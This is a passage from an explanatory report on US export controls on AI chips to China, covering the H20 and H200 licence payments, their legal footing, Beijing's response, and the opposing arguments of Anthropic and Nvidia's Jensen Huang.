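No court had to choose between these arguments, because the companies that would pay had little reason to sue. The Congressional Research Service points out that if Nvidia sued and won, the government could refuse the licences. Harrell expected other exporters to sue eventually if such fees became routine. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought the deal was probably unconstitutional but doubted that anyone would challenge it soon.

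Dong lists other parties that might have the right to sue. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the licences strengthened their Chinese competitors, and cloud companies could argue that they would lose Chinese customers who could now buy chips. California might claim lost revenue, since a payment that reduces Nvidia's profit also reduces the state tax it owes. A judge could reject these arguments for a right to sue. In the only suit known by early 2026, two Nvidia shareholders asked a Delaware court in January to make the company hand over its records about the payments, according to Montgomery (2026), in *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China*. They did not ask the court to cancel the deal. In March the Congressional Research Service found no court decision on the meaning of the fee ban.

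It is also unclear whether the government ever collected the 15 percent. In December 2025, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said the company held licences and was ready to pay (investingLive, *AMD ready to ship licensed AI chips to China*, 2025). AMD sold about $390 million worth of MI308s to China in the last quarter of that year, and 15 percent of that would be about $58.5 million. The administration did not write a payment into law until January 2026, and that payment applied to stronger chips at a higher rate.

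### China's response to the H20

Chinese regulators began to question the H20 within weeks of the American reversal. In July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, called in Nvidia to ask whether the chip contained "backdoors" that would let someone track it or switch it off remotely. Nvidia said it did not. The regulators had some reason to be suspicious, because people in Washington were discussing whether to require tracking features and kill switches in chips to prevent smuggling.

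In August, Chinese officials pressed local companies, especially those with links to the government, to stop buying Nvidia's chips, according to Bloomberg and Financial Times reports cited by Gordon. Chinese authorities were also investigating Nvidia's 2020 purchase of the networking company Mellanox under competition law, and examining whether Nvidia discriminated against Chinese customers by obeying the American export rules.

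Nvidia shipped no H20s to customers in China in the quarter that ended in July. It had hoped to sell up to $5 billion worth in the next quarter but sold about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call. The government's 15 percent of those sales would have been $7.5 million.

Nvidia blamed politics and stronger competition in China for the large H20 orders that never arrived. Pressure from Beijing is the more likely cause, because competition alone can hardly explain how fast sales fell. In the quarter of the ban, Chinese demand for the H20 was $7.1 billion, including orders that Nvidia could not deliver. Half a year later, H20 sales were less than 1 percent of that. Huawei's chips were improving, and in August DeepSeek released V3.1, a version of its model adapted to Chinese-made chips, but Chinese chipmakers had not improved nearly enough in that time to account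 for the drop.

The pressure was not a complete ban on American chips. AMD sold $390 million of them in late 2025, nearly eight times Nvidia's H20 sales in the previous quarter, although AMD is a much smaller supplier of AI chips.

The US government had treated the H20 as something that China badly wanted, and had used it first in trade talks and then as a source of revenue. Chinese companies did want the chip badly, but the Chinese government's priority was to make the country less dependent on American chips, and it was willing to let its companies go without some computing power for the time being.

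### The H200 and the 25 percent share

On 8 December 2025, after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a better chip than the H20, to approved customers in China. He said the United States would receive 25 percent, but did not specify of what. He promised AMD, Intel and other companies the same treatment.

The H200 has 6.7 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20 and more memory bandwidth. It was one generation behind Nvidia's best chips but far more powerful than anything the company had been allowed to sell to China since the October 2023 rule, so the claim that the chip was obsolete was no longer very convincing. Officials now relied on the argument about the technology stack. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a bureau press release that sales under controlled conditions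 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

This time the administration wrote the arrangement into law, in two documents that took effect on 15 January 2026. One was a BIS rule on licences and the other a tariff proclamation. Together they make a licensed chip take a detour:

1. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan.
2. Nvidia imports it into the United States, where the government collects a tariff of 25 percent of its value.
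3. An independent American laboratory tests a sample from the shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the licence allows.
4. Nvidia exports the chip to the approved buyer in China.

In practice, chips going from Taiwan to China have to pass through the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review only for chips exported from the United States, so a direct shipment from Taiwan to China is still almost certain to be refused.

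The tariff applies to little else. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) exempts chips for American data centres, research, repairs, start-ups, consumer products, industry and government, and lets the commerce secretary add more exemptions. It also rules out "drawback", the refund that importers can often claim when they re-export goods. Otherwise, Nvidia might have recovered the tariff when the chips left for China.

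BIS attached other conditions to the licences. Nvidia must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or take up factory capacity needed for American customers. Its shipments of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number it has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must have procedures to keep unauthorised users from renting the chips, and the application must name any remote users from China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

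The two payments differ in more than the rate.

| | 15 percent payment | 25 percent share |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | August 2025 | December 2025 |
| Chips | H20, AMD's MI308 | H200, AMD's MI325X and similar |
| Calculated on | revenue from sales in China | value of the chips at import |
| Legal form | none published | import tariff |
| Due | on sales in China | when the chips enter the United States |

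Under the later arrangement, the US government can collect the money at the American border without waiting for a sale in China, even if the Chinese authorities then refuse to let the chips in.

Collecting the money as a tariff gave the administration a statute to rely on, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a different law, on economic emergencies, did not authorise Trump to impose tariffs, but noted that Section 232 does authorise duties.

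It is unclear whether Section 232 covers this tariff. The commerce secretary had found that the United States depended too much on foreign chips, but the tariff spares nearly all the foreign chips that Americans use. It applies to chips that come to the country only because BIS requires it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a court might see this as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", the reverse of what the law allows. The bar on licence fees also remains a problem, because the government introduced the tariff together with the licences and seems to have designed it to collect Trump's 25 percent.

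The detour also removed the government's best defence against an Export Clause challenge. H200s for China leave from the United States, so the government can no longer argue that the exports start in Taiwan. The Congressional Research Service gives some arguments in the government's favour. Courts have traditionally given presidents some leeway on tariffs. A chip made in an American factory could also go to China without paying the tariff, and an imported chip for use in the United States might have to pay it if no exemption applied. But if there are few or no such chips, the tariff is hard to distinguish from a tax on exports to China.

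### Licensed sales in 2026

China's government was no keener on the H200 at first. Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that even before BIS published the new rule, the White House AI adviser David Sacks had said China was "rejecting" the chip. Washington later approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing restricted imports. In August NVIDIA still assumed no China revenue from data-centre computing chips in its forecast for the following quarter.

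In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. If customs officers valued the chips at their sale price, the 25 percent tariff on them would have been about $600 million. The sales were Nvidia's first substantial revenue from the licensing policy, but they equalled only about a third of Chinese demand for the H20 in the quarter of the April 2025 ban.

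On 17 November Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, told investors that Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips to China and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to a Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Reuters had reported earlier that month that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. By the diffusion rule's measure, 600,000 H200s are about twelve times the ordinary cap for a country such as Poland. Under the BIS volume limit, Nvidia could send that many to China only if it had shipped at least 1.2 million to customers in the United States.

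The estimated stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales figure of $2.4 billion. If that figure included all the chips, they would have sold for $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Either the Reuters estimate was too high, or Nvidia had recorded most of those sales in other quarters or not at all.

A full warehouse in Hong Kong would be reason enough to stop shipping, and Beijing's restrictions are the most likely explanation for the halt. But Nvidia also set up a board committee to oversee national security policy and export controls on the day of Kress's announcement, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The company's new chair, Harvey Jones, said the board recognised that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling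 AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The US government was also issuing its new restrictions on remote access and on chips for third countries. The January rule still allowed Nvidia to apply for H200 licences, but by early December 2026 the company had announced no plan to use them.

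## Anthropic's case for strict controls

Anthropic wanted the US government to refuse sales of both the H20 and the H200 to China. From January 2025 onwards, the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave their reasons in essays, submissions to the government and testimony to Congress. Their demands grew, but the argument behind them stayed nearly the same:

1. AI systems as capable as the best human experts in most fields may arrive within a few years.
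2. Compute largely decides who builds them first.
3. China has the engineers, electricity and data, but too few advanced chips, and it cannot soon make enough of its own.
4. If China's government had such systems as early as the democracies did, it could use them for repression and military advantage, and neither side would have time to make them safe.
5. The United States should therefore keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, away from China during these years.

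Anthropic (2025) told the White House in a March 2025 submission that it expected "powerful AI" as soon as late 2026 or 2027, meaning a system that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on its own for days or weeks. Amodei calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, to imagine ten million such minds arriving at once, some of them controlling drone swarms or analysing intelligence.

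He also wanted the United States to have a lead for the sake of safety. He thought that if the two countries were level, neither could risk slowing down, but that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe.

The evidence that chips are what holds China back is good, but less clear-cut than Anthropic suggests. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who named the chip embargo as his main constraint. Liang thought Chinese labs might need up to four times as much computing power as American ones for the same result. Anthropic also cited estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute, that since late 2021 American labs had increased their training compute fivefold a year and Chinese labs only threefold. Over three years, that difference would produce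 a 4.6-fold gap (5³ ÷ 3³). But the Chinese slowdown began in late 2021, before the first chip controls in the second half of 2022, so something else must have started it.

Chinese labs may lack compute partly because they have limited capital. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* lists this as a reason alongside the controls. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

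To show how far Chinese chips lagged, Anthropic pointed out that Huawei's Ascend 910C did half as much arithmetic per watt as Nvidia's GB200. This gap matters less in China than it would elsewhere, because China has plenty of electricity. Anthropic's own head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, told the Senate in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. Anthropic's production figures are more convincing. According to its comment, only about 20 percent of Huawei's 910B chips came out free of defects, and that share had not improved in five years.

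### Why a cheap Chinese model did not change the argument

About a week after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the release made the controls more important. He was responding to the idea that chips might matter less than people had thought, since DeepSeek had reported spending about $6 million to train V3, the model underneath R1. Nvidia's share price had fallen by about 17 percent after R1's release.

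Dario Amodei's main point was that when training gets cheaper, labs build better models rather than cut spending. Suppose, he wrote, that a $1 million model solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. Every tenfold increase in spending then adds 20 points. A discovery that doubles efficiency has the same effect as doubling the budget, which adds about 6 points (20 × log₁₀ 2), and every lab gains them once the idea spreads. The lab with ten times as many chips is still 20 points ahead. Labs keep spending at least as much as before because a better model is worth so much.

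This is a good argument if what matters is who is ahead. It is weaker if the danger comes from a fixed level of capability, because efficiency gains keep reducing the number of chips needed to reach that level. Amodei guessed that costs were falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a lab with a tenth of the compute would reach the same level about 20 months later (log 10 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.66 years), so controls would only delay China. He acknowledged that a lead might be temporary, but hoped the leader could stay ahead by using its AI to build better AI.

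Amodei also denied that DeepSeek had beaten the trend of falling costs. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet about a year earlier for "a few $10M's". On that trend, an equally good model should be four times cheaper after a year. He judged V3 to be worse by about a factor of two, so it should be about eight times cheaper than Sonnet. If Sonnet cost $40 million, for example, then on that trend, a model like V3 should have cost $5 million, close to what DeepSeek reported.

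The $6 million covered one training run, and DeepSeek had far more hardware than that suggests. Amodei cited reports, which he could not confirm, that it owned 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s worth about $1 billion. He guessed that the major American labs had only two or three times as many. In his view, the controls were never meant to stop a purchase the size of DeepSeek's. He argued that AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips, and that while smugglers can hide $1 billion worth of trade, $100 billion would be much harder to hide.

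If China got millions of chips, Amodei expected a "bipolar" world in which China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. If it did not, he thought only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful systems, at least for a while.

Amodei had written that DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than American labs were. But three months later, in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), Anthropic cited Liang's complaint about the chip shortage as evidence under the heading "DeepSeek Shows Controls Work". Both claims can be true if the shortage mainly affects the next, larger models. In that case, though, the main benefit of the controls was still a forecast in early 2025.

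### What Anthropic asked for

In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic asked the government to control the H20, arguing that the line between training and inference had blurred. To teach a model to reason, developers have it write many attempts at a problem and reward the good ones. Much of this training consists of generating text, which the H20 does well.

Anthropic also wanted agreements with countries where the risk of smuggling was high. Before such a country could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips, it would have to align its export controls with US rules, act against smuggling and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.

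By the time Anthropic commented on the diffusion rule on 29 April, the government had restricted the H20. Anthropic welcomed this and cited press reports that showed how much was at stake. China had received about a million H20s in 2024 and ordered another 1.3 million before the ban. By total processing performance (TPP), all of these together would equal:

2,300,000 × 2,368 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 344,000 H100s

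That is far more than DeepSeek was supposed to own, and nobody would have had to smuggle anything.

The comment supported the diffusion rule and asked the government not to pause it, even to improve it, because Chinese companies would use the time to stockpile chips. Anthropic requested three changes:

- **Unlicensed orders.** Anthropic wanted a lower limit than 1,700 H100s, about $40 million worth. It feared that smugglers would place several orders just below the limit. Ten shell companies could have bought 17,000 chips a year this way. Anthropic did not propose a number, leaving that to the government committee that reviews buyers.
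- **Enforcement.** BIS should get more money and more staff or tools for monitoring.
- **Country treatment.** Countries in the middle group with secure data centres should be able to move up or buy more chips, for example by signing an agreement. This would have loosened the rule for some of the countries Oracle was worried about.

Anthropic also liked the rule's limits on computing power abroad, because they would keep new data centres in the United States. It warned that the country might otherwise depend on foreign data centres within three to five years, as it already depended on foreign chip factories. This argument would apply even if no chips were smuggled to China.

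Nvidia ridiculed the submission, and two weeks later the government abandoned the rule. In June, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told a House committee that the controls would work only if the government enforced them and closed loopholes.

The July reversal on the H20 was a second defeat for Anthropic. It praised most of the White House's AI Action Plan that month but objected to the renewed sales. It conceded that Huawei made chips with more computing power than the H20. Anthropic had listed the Ascend 910C in its April comment at 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, against 148 trillion for the H20. But Huawei could not make enough of these chips, and no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth, which reasoning models need because they generate so much text. Anthropic also predicted that selling American chips would not divert China from self-reliance. Beijing soon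 pressed companies to avoid the H20, which gave that prediction some support.

In September 2025 Anthropic tightened the restrictions on its own customers. It already refused to serve users in China, but Chinese companies had kept using Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the refusal to any business more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in China or another unsupported country. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such businesses to share data or help the intelligence services wherever they operate, and that they might use Claude's answers to train competing models. An Anthropic executive gave the Financial Times the company's estimate of the lost revenue, "the low hundreds of millions of dollars," according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms*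 (2025).

By the time Chhabra testified on 2 December, the debate had moved from the H20 to more powerful chips. He called advanced chips and the tools to make them "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He asked the administration to refuse sales of the H200 or any similar chip, whoever made it. Six days later, Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China.

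Chhabra also wanted tighter controls on chipmaking machines. He argued that China can stockpile or smuggle finished chips, but a full set of machines would let it produce them for years. He wanted allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions, and he wanted Chinese factories to lose access to parts and repairs. He also asked Congress and the administration to consider limits on Chinese companies' access to advanced models at every American lab. Such limits would impose something like Anthropic's own policy on its competitors.

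His figures on the chip gap need some care, because Anthropic later cited a much smaller one. He said that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best and that companies made probably a hundred times as many of them. Together, those figures imply a gap of 400 to 1. Anthropic's paper *2028* (May 2026) cited a forecast that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much processing power as Nvidia in 2026, a gap of 25 to 1. The two comparisons do not cover quite the same chips or years.

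The paper describes two possible futures. In the one Anthropic prefers, the government closes the loopholes and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by putting them to use faster and selling them cheaply abroad. Anthropic put the American lead in May 2026 at several months or more. It cited a study estimating that tighter restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. At Amodei's guess of a fourfold efficiency gain each year, an 11-fold advantage equals about 21 months of efficiency gains, which is within the range Anthropic hopes for.

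Anthropic grew more worried about remote access over time. In February 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that he was "less immediately concerned" about it, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at once, whereas chips that reach China stay there. The agreements Anthropic proposed in March covered smuggling but not remote access, which it added in April. In the 2026 paper, Anthropic cited a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on controlled chips in South-East Asia.

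Anthropic's view of distillation, training a model on another model's answers, changed even more. In January 2025 Amodei took no position on reports that DeepSeek had done this with American models, and he called DeepSeek's staff "smart, curious researchers". By May 2026 Anthropic was calling large-scale distillation by Chinese labs "systematic industrial espionage" and wanted Congress to make clear that it was illegal.

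Anthropic asked for less in one respect, since neither the Senate testimony nor the 2026 paper proposes bringing back limits on how many chips friendly countries can buy. It instead supported the Trump administration's efforts to export American AI. But it still opposed sales to China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that Amodei asked Washington in a September 2026 essay to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China".

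### Objections

The case for strict controls depends heavily on when transformative AI will arrive. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, attacked Anthropic's dates in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Amodei had expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and a year later the company was writing about 2028. Ding joked that such AI is "always two years away from being two years away". The forecast slipped less than he suggests, because Anthropic said these systems would have arrived by 2028. AI also improved quickly in the meantime. With early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025.

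Ding's more serious point is that a powerful model does not immediately make a country powerful. Electricity took decades to transform armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, so he doubts that China would make better use of equally good AI than the US would. If AI takes ten years or more to change the balance of power, a lead of a year or two in 2028 matters much less, and the long-term drawbacks of the controls matter more.

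He is probably right about factories and most of the military. Hacking is different, because the attacker needs little more than the software. Chhabra told the Senate that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations in 2025, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. (Chip controls would not have prevented this, since the hackers used an American model.)

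One of those long-term drawbacks is that controls may speed up China's own chip industry. Amodei largely conceded this, telling ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years. He thought that hardly mattered, because the critical period would be over by 2030 at the latest. Anthropic adds that China was already spending heavily on chips before the controls began. This argument fits the government better than companies like Tencent, which wanted to keep buying from Nvidia and, while they could, had less reason to invest in Huawei's chips. The drawback may be acceptable if Amodei is right about the dates, but if Ding is right, the United States could end up with a stronger Chinese competitor and little benefit from the controls.

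It is also difficult to test whether the controls work. In July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones (Zimmermann 2026, *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*). Anthropic was saying that month that Chinese labs were closing the gap through distillation (Seth 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic may well be right. But if lagging Chinese models are taken as evidence that the controls work, and competitive ones only as evidence of loopholes, then no Chinese model could count as evidence against the controls.

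Controls may also make it harder to agree on safety with China. Ding doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer and thinks tighter controls will undermine cooperation, especially if an agreement relied on chips to verify compliance. He allows that the controls might still be worth it. Amodei thought an agreement was unlikely anyway unless there was overwhelming evidence of danger, and said that China had shown little interest in earlier talks. Anthropic holds that talks have the best chance when the United States is far ahead.

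In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called on the industry to slow down and acknowledged that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation. But he also wanted to slow China's progress enough to widen the American lead over the next three to five years, according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). The Chinese state newspaper quoted an industry commentator who found the two aims contradictory and attributed them to commercial interests. Trump also objected, calling the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that helps China (Hsiao, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, 2026).

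State media would probably have attacked the essay whatever it said about chips. Still, the commentator had a point, because a country that is behind has little reason to accept a slowdown that keeps it behind. Earlier in 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had suggested an incentive. Democracies would share chips within a coalition, deny them to adversaries and gradually admit other countries that met the coalition's standards. One standard is rejecting AI-powered repression, so China's present government is unlikely to seek membership.

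## The chipmakers' case for selling to China

On 3 December 2025, Jensen Huang explained why he thought Nvidia should compete in China to an audience at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The day before, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra had asked the administration to refuse sales of the H200. Like Anthropic, Huang thought China had excellent engineers and plenty of electricity. But he concluded that China would get AI chips one way or another, and that American companies should sell them.

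The American technology stack argument is that the United States can best lead in AI if the whole world, including China, builds its AI on American chips and software. Huang argues that if Nvidia leaves China, Huawei would have the market to itself and use the revenue to improve. China's developers, who by his count are half of the world's AI researchers, would then write their software for Huawei's chips. Chinese companies would export the chips, software and models together, and other countries would come to depend on them. If Nvidia stays, the developers would keep using its platform and the sales would help pay for American research.

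### Five layers

Huang thinks people pay too much attention to AI models. In CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), he described AI as a "five-layer cake" and assessed the race in each layer.

| Layer | Huang's assessment in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Energy | China has twice as much as the United States |
| Chips | the United States is several generations ahead |
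| Infrastructure | China builds much faster; an American AI data centre takes about three years |
| Models | the best American models are about six months ahead, but China is well ahead in open ones |
| Applications | the United States risks falling behind, because its public is more afraid of AI |

He considered applications the most important layer, since the country that uses a technology first and most widely gains the most from it. The American lead was largest in chips, and he saw no sense in giving up a huge chip market to protect a lead in models. In April 2026, during a discussion of Anthropic, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this would sacrifice the chip industry "all for the benefit of one company".

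Huang is right that a country can have the best models and still fall behind. But Chinese labs buy chips to build and run models, so selling to them helps the American chip industry while somewhat reducing the American lead in models.

### Whether China needs Nvidia's chips

Huang told Patel that China already had as much computing power as people feared it might acquire. Anthropic had just announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company held it back from public release. Huang said Anthropic had trained it on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power, and that this kind of computing power was abundant in China.

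Chinese factories cannot buy the best chipmaking machines, so they make AI chips with an older process, known as 7-nanometre. Huang considered these chips roughly equal to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which he said labs had used to train most of today's models. Older chips need more electricity for the same work, which is a serious problem in the United States, where data centres are short of power. Huang argued that China has so much power that a company there can connect four or ten times as many chips.

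It can do so only if someone makes that many chips. Patel cited estimates that China had about a tenth of America's computing power. Huang replied that Huawei had just had a record year and shipped "millions" of chips. But he was inconsistent about the gap, calling China's computing power enormous and saying in the same conversation that the United States had 100 times more than anywhere else. If that ratio is even roughly right, extra chips from Nvidia would make a big difference to China.

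Patel also saw a tension between Huang's claims that Nvidia's chips were good enough to beat Huawei's and that China would manage just as well without them. Huang saw no contradiction, because customers who cannot get the better chip will take the only one available. That explains why Huawei's sales rise when Nvidia leaves, but it doesn't show that Chinese labs can do equally good work with Huawei's chips. Huang said the main advantage of Nvidia's chips was that they were easier to program. When Patel insisted that better chips also meant more computing power, Huang answered, "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?"

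Huang accepted that there was a danger. When Patel described a Chinese lab using Nvidia chips to find the flaws in American software before anyone else, Huang said, "It's not good. So let's not let it happen." He proposed talks between American and Chinese researchers about what not to use AI for, and he wanted American labs to get Nvidia's newest chips first. Researchers could hold such talks whether or not Nvidia sold chips to China. Early access to new chips helps American labs stay ahead, but it helps less if Chinese labs can buy the previous generation.

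### Huawei and the lesson of 5G

At CSIS, Huang compared AI with 5G mobile networks. He said Huawei had a billion phone users in China to itself, which let it grow very large. It then exported its equipment to the countries of the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Countries are reluctant to replace a network once they have built their services on it. Huang expected China to do the same with AI.

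He thought this could happen quickly. China's semiconductor industry was doubling every year, he said, while the industry elsewhere grew by 20 to 30 percent. At those rates, taking 25 percent for the rest of the world, China would close a tenfold gap in about five years:

log 10 ÷ log (2 ÷ 1.25) ≈ 4.9

No industry keeps doubling for long, and fast growth is easier from a small base. But if growth continued for a few years at even half the rate Huang gave, a policy that gave Huawei more customers would have a real drawback.

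The larger problem is that Beijing was also protecting Huawei's market. Huang joked at CSIS that Nvidia might be the first company that both the United States and China had banned. If China keeps Nvidia's chips out, Huawei has the market to itself whatever the United States decides.

Beijing's wish for self-reliance explains the refusals better than the quality of the chips does. Huang blamed quality. "We can't degrade the chips that we sell to China," he told reporters the same day, according to Brown (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*. "They won't accept that." But Beijing later also held up most imports of the H200, which Nvidia had not degraded. The H200 was an older chip by then, but its age is unlikely to be the reason, because Chinese internet companies had been willing to buy the much weaker H20.

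Chinese regulators also used the weakened chips against Nvidia. China's competition authorities made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the terms on which they approved its purchase of Mellanox, by obeying American export controls and selling China inferior products (Game Industry Library, 2026, summarising Nvidia's annual report).

Beijing probably turned against American chips in part because the United States kept restricting them, and one could defend Huang on that ground. A Chinese company that had lost access to the A100 in 2022, the H800 in 2023 and the H20 in 2025 had good reason to look for another supplier. But this defense is mainly an argument against imposing the controls in the first place, because by the end of 2025 lifting them could not restore the trust that Chinese buyers had lost.

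Huawei would also have to compete abroad, where countries can buy Nvidia's newest products. Patel thought foreign buyers were unlikely to choose 7-nanometre chips over chips several generations ahead. Huang answered that manufacturing mattered less than people assumed. He said that between Hopper and Blackwell, the transistors improved by about 75 percent while the whole system became 50 times better because of design, networking and software. Huawei can work on all of those without better chipmaking machines. But if Nvidia improves its systems fiftyfold in three years, Huawei has a lot of catching up to do before foreign buyers prefer its products on merit.

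### CUDA and the developers

Huang answers that buyers do not choose on the chip alone. To use a GPU well, a programmer has to divide a calculation into thousands of pieces and keep all the chip's arithmetic units supplied with data. CUDA is Nvidia's software platform for doing this. It includes a way of writing programs for the GPU, a compiler that translates them into instructions for the chip, and libraries of ready-made routines for common jobs such as multiplying large tables of numbers. Most AI developers never write CUDA code, but use free tools such as PyTorch, which call Nvidia's libraries in the background.

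Nvidia makes its CUDA software only for its own chips. A developer who moves to Huawei's chips has to use Huawei's software instead. A simple PyTorch program may need few changes, but labs that want the best performance from their hardware write special routines by hand, which their engineers then have to rewrite and tune for the new chip.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025), Huang described how such a platform grows. As more of Nvidia's chips come into use, more developers write software for them. That software makes the chips more useful, so Nvidia sells more of them and attracts more developers. Leaving China would take half of the world's AI developers out of this cycle, and they would start a similar one for a Chinese platform. When the interviewer, Ben Thompson, called this the real long-term threat to CUDA, Huang agreed.

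The effect would reach other countries through open models. Chinese labs publish many of the best ones, and anyone can download them. Huang told Patel that these models ran best on Nvidia's chips because that was what their developers used. If Chinese labs began to design them for Huawei's hardware, a company in India or the Middle East that wanted to run a Chinese model would have a reason to buy Huawei's chips too. He said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei first.

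This is the most original part of his case, and it does not require Chinese chips to be as good as Nvidia's. A somewhat slower chip that immediately runs the buyer's chosen model can be a better purchase than a faster one that needs months of engineering.

Huang's argument requires that switching away from Nvidia's chips be hard, and the evidence for that is mixed. Patel noted that Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. Huang replied that this took a lot of work. It did, but Anthropic could afford it, and so could Alibaba or Tencent. University groups and small companies probably depend much more on CUDA, because they cannot pay a team to rewrite their software. But the large Chinese labs build most of the models that matter for Huang's argument, and DeepSeek had already adapted one to Chinese chips in August 2025.

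Patel also asked why selling chips would create lasting dependence when Tesla's cars and Apple's phones had not. Both sold very well in China, but Chinese manufacturers still came to dominate both markets. Huang said that a driver can change brands easily, whereas computing platforms such as x86 (the design behind most PC processors) and ARM (the one behind most phone processors) are very hard to replace. He is right about the difference, but a Chinese lab does not have to switch all at once. It can train its next model on Nvidia's chips while its engineers prepare the software for Huawei's. If it stops buying Nvidia's chips two years later, it will still have benefited from them, and the United States will have no lasting influence.

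The United States could threaten to cut off China's supply of American chips, but that threat is why the Chinese government wants its own. If the United States promised never to use this leverage, China's dependence would still earn Nvidia money but would do less for national security.

### The same argument from officials

When the Trump administration decided to allow H20 sales again in July 2025, its officials used different parts of Huang's case. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, argued that selling a less capable chip would keep Huawei from having the whole Chinese market and using it to expand abroad. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers hooked was closer to Huang's point about software.

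Both men presented the H20's weakness as a reason to sell it. Lutnick called it Nvidia's fourth-best chip. This reassured people who worried about China's military, but it is hard to reconcile with Huang's argument, which depends on developers preferring Nvidia's chip to Huawei's. The officials wanted a chip good enough to keep Chinese developers on CUDA but too weak to help them much. The H20 came closer to meeting both aims for training models than for running them. In December 2025 the administration moved towards Huang's position by allowing sales of the H200.

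Huang's argument provides no reason for a payment like the 15 percent the administration asked for. If the aim is to keep customers away from Huawei, a charge that Nvidia may pass on to them works against that aim.

### What China is worth to Nvidia

Republican senator John Kennedy skipped Huang's meeting with the Senate Banking Committee's Republicans in December 2025. Brown reported that Kennedy told reporters he did not regard Huang as an "objective, credible source" on selling chips to China because Huang wanted to make more money. In May 2025, Huang had put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year and said that the H20 ban had forced Nvidia to give up $15 billion in sales, according to Stratechery.

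He added that the lost sales would have brought in about $3 billion in taxes, which seems too high. To owe that much at the federal corporate rate of 21 percent, Nvidia would have needed a profit of more than $14 billion on those $15 billion of sales.

The *Segment Information* in NVIDIA's accounts gives a firmer idea of the company's stake, listing revenue from customers headquartered in China, including Hong Kong, for fiscal years that end in late January.

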